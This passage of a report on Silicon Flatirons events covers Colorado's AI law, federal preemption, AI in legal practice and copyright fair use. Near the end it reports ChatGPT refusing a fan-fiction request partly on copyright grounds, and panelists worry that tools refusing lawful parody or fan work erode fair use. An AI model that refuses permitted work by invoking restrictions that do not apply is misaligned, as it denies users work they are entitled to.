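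Weiser was also more comfortable regulating developers than deployers. Companies were adding AI to so much ordinary software that broad duties on deployers could reach almost every business and public agency in the state, while it was reasonable to ask developers to assess the risks of the uses they intended for their products. This is a good argument against requiring an impact assessment from every shop that uses a chatbot, but it is less convincing for the worst case in his speech, in which Dutch tax authorities used a self-learning model to look for childcare benefit fraud and penalized families on its risk scores alone. As many as 26,000 parents were wrongly accused, and more than a thousand children ended up in foster care. Much of the blame lay with how the authorities used the model, so a law that dealt mainly with developers might not have covered it.

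Weiser's last worry was about Colorado "trying to go at it alone". In the worst case, the state's law would differ from others and drive away startups. He hoped Congress would act or, failing that, that states would coordinate as they had on privacy, so that a company could comply with one state's law without breaking another's. He also warned against rules that established companies promote because they can afford to comply and newcomers can't.

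Weiser complained that the legislature had passed the 2024 act late in its session, with less consultation than the state's privacy law had received. He, Polis and Rodriguez had already written to interested groups promising to revise the act. The legislature also passed the replacement quickly, 12 days after it was introduced, although the task force and the working group had already discussed the main disputes by then.

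By October 2026 Weiser's office had received requests for more time. It kept the January 1 start date but said it would concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjusted. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, Crenshaw (2026) objected that this promise would not bind future decisions. Crenshaw wanted duties to begin at least a year after the final rules or, failing that, a grace period or staged deadlines, and complained that the office had published no cost estimate. The Chamber has an interest in delay, but the point about the promise is sound. Weiser took office in 2019 and is near the end of a second four-year term, so a successor will make most of the enforcement decisions.

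### Whether state experiments are worth the cost

Christopher Yoo, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, had been more skeptical of state rules at the Center's flagship conference in February 2024. He was talking about the twenty or so state privacy laws enacted by then, but his argument also applies to AI. His remarks appear in Silicon Flatirons' *Global Fractures in Technology Policy* (2024). He spoke on a panel about competition, networks and large language models, moderated by Krishnamurthy, with the law professor Babette Boliek, the antitrust lawyer Henry Hauser and Richard Whitt of the GLIA Foundation.

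American lawyers often defend state regulation by calling the states laboratories, where one can try a policy and others can learn from it. Yoo thought such experiments were less useful for internet services because conditions don't vary much from one state to another. He also cited the history of telephones as a warning. When the federal government failed to regulate the early industry, state utility commissions began regulating it and never stopped. Regulators then divided the cost of local lines between local and long-distance service in ways that served other policy goals. Prices stopped reflecting costs, which hindered the government's efforts years later to get companies to compete.

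Yoo acknowledged that companies can operate under differing state laws. Contract and accident law vary by state, he said, "and somehow, we still sell products". Companies also follow separate state rules on what to do after a data breach, which he called "a whopping pain" but manageable. He would have preferred a federal privacy law but had little confidence that Congress would pass one.

Colorado and California, whose rules on automated decisions both take effect on January 1, 2027, show the difficulties that differing state rules might create for AI companies. Suppose a lender's software recommends whether to approve a loan, and a trained employee reviews the recommendation with the rest of the file and has the authority to overrule it. By Zweifel-Keegan's account, California's rules don't cover that software because a person is still making the decision. Colorado's law probably does, if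 the recommendation is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome. California also excludes many smaller businesses and in some cases requires companies to let people opt out of automated decisions. A startup may struggle to work through these differences without the lawyers a large lender can hire, which was also one of Weiser's concerns.

Yoo's objection to treating states as laboratories is less persuasive. States can learn from one another when they face the same problem and nobody knows the answer, even if hiring software works much the same way in Denver and Sacramento. Similar conditions might make the results easier to compare. A better objection is that a law has to take effect before anyone can learn whether it works. Colorado's first law never did, so legislators learned something about drafting and lobbying but nothing about whether a duty of care reduces discrimination.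 Ohm, who argued for continuous oversight later that day, was more willing than Yoo to let states differ.

### The 2025 flagship and federal preemption

The Center made the subject the theme of its next flagship conference, on February 2 and 3, 2025, two days after the Colorado task force's last meeting. Silicon Flatirons' *Examining The New Federalism in Technology Policy* (2025) describes a "New Federalism" in which states make technology policy because Congress has done little about privacy, data security or AI. Weiser was to present on a panel about what this meant for communications policy. The other speakers were David Don of Comcast, Chris Lewis of the advocacy group Public Knowledge, Nicholas Degani of the Digital Progress Institute and Lisa Hone, a congressional lawyer. Questions on the program included how states could build expertise and how companies could cope with a patchwork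 of laws.

Ellen Goodman of Rutgers Law School spoke about state efforts to govern AI. The Rutgers Institute for Information Policy and Law calls the talk a keynote address, while the Center's program lists Goodman as one of two presenters on a panel that Ohm moderated. The other presenter was Brianna Titone, a state representative who co-sponsored the Colorado AI Act and was vice chair of the task force. Titone had defended the act as a way to "double check" that an automated hiring process hadn't discriminated.

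The program listed them on a panel with Surden, Whitt and Adam Burrows, a co-founder of the investment firm Range Ventures, which had given the task force its views the previous October. They were to discuss whether states should take a laissez-faire approach or "strong precautionary steps", and how competition with China should affect that choice. Titone and Burrows came from opposite sides of Colorado's own debate.

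Another panel dealt with state laws that protect a person's name and likeness. Zahra Takhshid of the University of Denver was to present, with Kaminski, Annemarie Bridy of Google and Mike Conover of the AI company Brightwave as panelists. These laws are older than generative AI, but a model that can imitate anyone may be subject to many of them at once. A company can therefore face different rules in different states even if no state passes a law about AI.

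The telecommunications panel raised a legal point that also matters for AI. A federal appeals court had held in *ACA Connects v. Bonta* that only federal regulatory authority can preempt, or displace, state authority. By that reasoning, states are free to regulate if the federal government declines to.

That is roughly what has happened with AI. President Trump warned states against regulating it in late 2025, but six months later more states were doing so, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026). Colorado has a law on automated decisions, and in 2026 it also passed one that requires chatbot operators to estimate users' ages, disclose that the chatbot isn't human and have a procedure for users at risk of suicide.

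In Congress, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, circulated a draft in June that would preempt state laws for three years. A safety group said the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported that at the end of November the technology industry was still asking for a single national rulebook, while Congress was considering a federal floor. A floor would give people in every state a minimum level of protection, but it would generally let states go further, so companies would still face different rules in Colorado and California.

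### Use and infrastructure in 2026

The Center's 2026 events gave more attention to how people use AI and to the power and water it needs. The flagship event in February was about growing asymmetries. On March 5, a lunch-hour session introduced data centers and their energy demand. The next day's conference, *Using AI Well*, included speakers from trust and safety (keeping abuse off online services), utilities, and water and energy regulation.

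Yoo's argument against state experiments is weakest for data centers. Unlike an AI model, which may be the same product everywhere, a data center needs land, electricity and often water in a particular place. A dry county with an overloaded grid therefore has good reason to want different rules from a wet county with spare power.

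## AI in legal practice and copyright

Most speakers at the Center's events were lawyers or professors, and from late 2022 they had to consider how AI would affect their own work. On November 10, 2022, Surden gave the law school's 47th annual Austin W. Scott, Jr. Lecture, according to Colorado Law. The lecture would introduce how AI and law affect each other, according to the program, Silicon Flatirons' *2022 Austin W. Scott, Jr. Lecture Series*. OpenAI released ChatGPT later that month.

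Lawyers had mostly seen slow change from AI by November 2021, when Patrick Shelby covered a Center conference for Law Week Colorado in *The State of the Art of Artificial Intelligence in the Practice of Law*. Jason Adaska, who directed the innovation lab at the law firm Holland & Hart, told the conference that tools for finding clauses in contracts and searching case law were improving, but "we're not seeing a big phase shift". Maura Grossman of the University of Waterloo had helped show a decade earlier that trained software could find relevant documents in a lawsuit better than attorneys could. Courts first accepted the method in 2012, but many lawyers still resisted it, partly because law firms stood to lose revenue. Surden had studied AI for about 20 years and found it somewhat disappointing for 17 of them, but by July 2025 he was calling language models "absolutely revolutionary" in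 an interview with CU Boulder (2025).

### What GPT-4 could do in April 2023

The Center held "Exploring Generative AI and Law" on April 21, 2023, a month after OpenAI released GPT-4. Silicon Flatirons published the transcript, *Exploring Generative AI and Law* (2023), on May 16, with links to a video of each session. Surden showed GPT-4 drafting a merger agreement and a motion for summary judgment, which asks a judge to decide a case without a trial. He rated both as equal to a new law firm associate's first draft. When he tried the older GPT-3 in January 2022, it failed to draft such a motion and generated a statement that an apple has four legs.

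Pablo Arredondo, co-founder of the legal software company Casetext, thought GPT-4's ability to read would help lawyers more than its ability to write. One large company kept facing the same expert witnesses, who testified that its products were unsafe. It wanted to give the software everything a witness had written or said under oath and get back questions about the inconsistencies. Arredondo told the company this wouldn't work, but it did. He also reported that GPT-4 had scored in about the 90th percentile on the bar exam, up from about the 10th for an earlier model. He was selling a product based on GPT-4 and had worked with OpenAI on the test, so he had reason to pick favorable examples.

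Daniel Schwarcz, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, had tested the older ChatGPT on law school exams in several subjects and found that it earned about a C-plus. He was more impressed that a lawyer could ask GPT-4 for a contract and have it find and fix the ambiguities within minutes, which could take months with human associates. Adaska pointed out that the model could handle only about 100 pages at once. A lawyer answering a patent examiner might need it to compare the client's application with two earlier patents, which could exceed that limit.

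### Whether the savings reach people who can't afford a lawyer

A 2021 report by the Colorado Access to Justice Commission found that most people with civil legal problems, such as disputes over housing or family matters, must try to resolve them without legal help. Surden was the only speaker at a session on this problem, which Silicon Flatirons held and also streamed online on September 26, 2023, as part of its *AI Ethics Series*. According to the announcement, he would explore whether AI could provide reliable help in family law, immigration and landlord-tenant disputes.

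Speakers had argued about this in April. Schwarcz said the country had too many lawyers but far too few for people who needed a will, a divorce or a custody agreement. He imagined a lawyer entering a few facts, spending 15 minutes on the draft will and charging $100. Megan Ma of Stanford's center for legal informatics hoped legal aid clinics could use the technology to help more clients.

Whether this happens depends partly on how lawyers charge. A lawyer who bills by the hour earns less when the work takes less time, which was one reason for the resistance Grossman described. Adaska expected practices with fixed fees to adopt AI first because they had the most to gain, but they gain by keeping the savings. Competition might then lower prices, though nobody on the panel offered evidence that it would. Botan and Surden summarized a private roundtable held a day earlier, where one example was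 a lawsuit between two big companies with three million emails to review. GPT-4 was faster than older software and missed less, but both companies could already afford lawyers.

Access to the software was also uneven. Arredondo said a shortage of chips had forced Casetext to stop giving free accounts to all students and judges. Ma worried about the large gap in quality between free ChatGPT and paid GPT-4, since people who couldn't afford a lawyer would probably use the free one. Surden wanted a free public option and compared the technology to electricity and running water. Schwarcz was less convinced that everyone needed direct access and thought cheaper lawyers might do more good, because someone with expertise would still check the result.

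### Errors and the duty to check

Surden's own tests showed why checking mattered. GPT-4 misclassified the Netflix trademark but changed its answer when he corrected it. Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which used a version of the same model, responded emphatically that he was wrong. Ma asked whether someone who didn't know trademark law would have given in. This problem is more serious than an occasional mistake because the people who most need legal help are the least able to tell when the software is wrong.

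The panel thought engineers could reduce the errors. Software can first search a database, then add the passages it finds to the user's request and have the model answer from them. Adaska expected accuracy to be less of a concern within months. Schwarcz recommended asking the model for direct quotations and looking them up, as a junior associate checks citations. One participant at the roundtable objected that writing the prompts and checking the answers could take longer than doing the task without the model.

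Law360's *Colo. Atty Suspended For Using 'Sham' ChatGPT Case Law* describes a Colorado lawyer who asked ChatGPT for cases to support a motion and read none of them. He had never drafted that kind of motion and turned to ChatGPT after spending more than six hours on it. On the morning of the hearing, he realized that some of the cases might not exist. An attorney for the state's ethics regulator called such incidents a "lawyer problem", according to Law360's *Regulator Says Attys Hit For AI Use Have Themselves To Blame*. That seems fair to lawyers, who have the duty and training to check cases, but it doesn't help a tenant who asks a chatbot how to fight an eviction.

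In early 2024, *Colorado Lawyer*'s "Artificial Intelligence and Professional Conduct" called for reexamining the state's rules for lawyers but left any amendments to a standing committee. Silicon Flatirons' announcement for an April 2024 session on bias treated understanding generative AI as part of the competence that lawyers and judges owe the public.

### Whether software may practice law

States generally let only licensed lawyers advise people on their own cases, and anyone else who does so may be guilty of the unauthorized practice of law. The Center took up this restriction on October 24, 2023, at an event called "ChatGPT Should be Admitted to Practice Law in Colorado. Talk Amongst Yourselves". Bernthal and Elisa Overall of the Access to Justice Commission were to introduce it. The Center's event page links to a video and lists a talk by a Mr. Lynch, described as a thought experiment,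 on whether GPT-4 was ready to replace human lawyers or compete with them. The next session was on what Colorado's rules allowed.

It was still a thought experiment almost two years later, in August 2025, when the Rocky Mountain AI Interest Group invited Surden and Jason Lynch, a company lawyer and member of the Access to Justice Commission, to speak on the same themes. The group's announcement, *AI and the Future of Legal Services*, stated that offering such tools to the public was "currently unlawful".

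At the April 2023 conference, an audience member who worked in healthcare asked what would happen when a murder defendant came to court with a defense written by a chatbot. Arredondo said Casetext accepted only attorneys as customers, because its answers could look like firmer legal advice than they were. Schwarcz thought professions had often abused licensing to protect themselves from competition, but he still considered it necessary. Surden replied that people were also being harmed because they got no legal or medical advice at all. A complete ban on legal advice from chatbots would protect people who could hire a lawyer but might be harmed by trusting a chatbot instead, but it could also hurt people who would miss a court deadline without a chatbot's help.

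### How junior lawyers would learn

Schwarcz wanted law students to learn research and writing without AI before they used it, as children learn arithmetic before they get a calculator. He compared AI to a calculator that sometimes makes mistakes, which students would need to be able to notice. (The transcript attributes part of this answer to Adaska, but the speaker says he is a law professor.) Arredondo agreed, though he said his marketing team might not. He would rather hire someone who had struggled with a blank page than someone who had only improved GPT-4's drafts.

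Neither Schwarcz nor Ma wanted to preserve all the work that junior associates used to do. As a young associate in 2004, Schwarcz had spent hours searching documents for keywords and billed clients thousands of dollars for it. Ma thought software might speed up training by adding notes to a draft that explained a firm's preferences, which new associates otherwise took a year or two to learn.

Martha Palmer, a computer scientist and linguist at the University of Colorado Boulder, asked where the next generation of experts would come from if GPT-4 could do the work of paralegals, new programmers and editorial assistants, and employers hired fewer of them as a result. Better teaching might not solve this problem. A law school can forbid AI for a year, but a law firm's clients may not pay for an associate's training. Each firm also has a reason to let its competitors train associates and then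 hire them.

The Center returned to the subject on November 10, 2025, with a discussion between Surden and Levine, followed by a panel of local experts. The Center's announcement listed hiring and the training of junior lawyers as concerns, and lower costs and more diligent work as possible benefits.

### A flood of plausible text

AI could also make legal writing so cheap to produce that it overwhelms the people who have to read it. A federal agency usually has to invite and consider public comments before it adopts a rule. Silicon Flatirons' *Panel Descriptions* explained before the April 2023 conference that a good comment or patent application used to take a lawyer a lot of time, and that officials could easily dismiss the bad ones. If anyone can produce plausible text for almost nothing, officials will get much more of it and can no longer sort it by how well it reads. On the morning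 of the conference, Surden gave the example of a patent application for a made-up product called "axolotlite", which he thought might get past a busy examiner at first.

The danger is probably greater for comments to agencies than for patents. Patent applicants pay fees, and however well they write, an examiner has to compare their claims with earlier inventions. Commenting is free, and AI can word every comment differently, so a search for duplicates won't find them all. An agency also can't ignore comments just because they were written with AI, since some will come from people who mean what they say but couldn't have written it so well.

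The subject was on the program for the afternoon panel, but the speakers never got to it. Orly Lobel of the University of San Diego came closest when she argued that agencies should use AI themselves. Workplace safety inspectors could use it to decide where to go, and the Federal Trade Commission could search consumer contracts for unenforceable clauses. Similar software might sort public comments, though it would then influence whose comments an official heard. Another panelist, Eliana Colunga of the University of Colorado Boulder, recalled a workshop a few years earlier where people discussed having AI listen to preschoolers and flag those whose speech differed from the norm. The idea frightened her because there are many acceptable ways to speak. Software that sorts comments could similarly misjudge people who write unusually.

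### Copyright and the people who rely on fair use

Fair use lets people copy some copyrighted work without permission. Courts consider the purpose of the copying, the kind of work, how much someone copied and the effect on the market for the original. Reid moderated a panel on the subject in April 2023 with Fiesler, the computer scientist Daniel Acuña and Viva Moffat, a law professor at the University of Denver.

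Moffat saw "a pretty strong argument" that training a model was fair use. She compared it most closely to Google Books, for which Google had copied millions of books so that people could search them. She also recalled that film studios had panicked about the video recorder, which then brought them a huge new market. Fiesler usually favored fair use and felt fairly positive about it here, but she pointed out that Google used books to make a search engine, while an AI company could use Drake's songs to make a Drake song. An imitation of Drake had spread online that week. It copied no existing song, and Moffat thought copyright would not help Drake.

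Fiesler also helped with the legal work of a group that supports fan fiction, whose writers borrow characters from other people's books and films. Many of these writers were upset that companies had trained AI on their stories, though they might have been expected to defend fair use. Fiesler thought people were turning to copyright because the United States had few other laws that dealt with their objections about consent and lost jobs. Acuña added that software for detecting plagiarism is bad at recognizing paraphrases, so a writer may not be able to tell whether a model has reused their work.

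The Center held "Generative AI and Copyright" in a courtroom on October 6, 2023, with a livestream. Its event listing does not include speakers. On November 6, 2025, Xiyin Tang of the University of California, Los Angeles, was to discuss how intellectual property law could better protect creative workers, according to Silicon Flatirons. The next day's conference, "AI and the Future of Copyright Politics", was also about what everyone else might lose from such protection.

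The Silicon Flatirons announcement, which named no speakers, put creators, copyright owners and opponents of AI on one side and the AI industry on the other. Advocates for ordinary users, who had long defended fair use, were caught in between. A fan who edits film clips into a parody, a mechanic who copies a machine's software to repair it and a library that records a book for blind readers may all need to copy without permission. If courts or Congress narrowed fair use to stop AI companies from copying whole works, these people could lose a defense too, and few of them could afford licenses. But if fair use stays broad, an illustrator may get nothing from a company whose model now competes for the same jobs.

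A rule based mainly on competition would solve part of the problem. It would distinguish a recording for blind readers, which rarely replaces a sale of the printed book, from a model that produces background music, which may well replace the musicians whose work it was trained on. Remixes are harder because some compete with the original.

In September 2026 a federal appeals court ruled that ROSS Intelligence's use of Westlaw's case summaries to train a rival legal search tool was not fair use, but the court distinguished the tool from generative AI, according to The Rio Times' *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026). According to Authors Alliance's *The Big Amici Party in the OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation* (2026), two California judges ruled for AI companies on fair use in June 2025, though one said such copying would often be illegal, and the main suits against OpenAI and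 Microsoft were still pending in November 2026.

The April 2023 panel also discussed who, if anyone, owns what a model produces. The Copyright Office had refused to protect images without a human author, including those a comic book's creator had made with the image generator Midjourney. Fiesler agreed that typing "girl in a red dress" wasn't authorship, but she was less sure about someone who wrote a five-paragraph prompt and revised it a hundred times. Moffat wondered whether copyright should require more creativity if AI was going to add billions of works a year.

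A student asked whether developers could give a model the copyright rules and tell it not to break them. Fiesler said ChatGPT had already refused to write her an erotic Batman story, partly on copyright grounds. Moffat did not want a system to decide automatically that her use wasn't fair. Some fan fiction and parody is lawful, and if the most popular AI tools refuse to help with any of it, people will lose some of the benefit of fair use even if no court narrows the doctrine.
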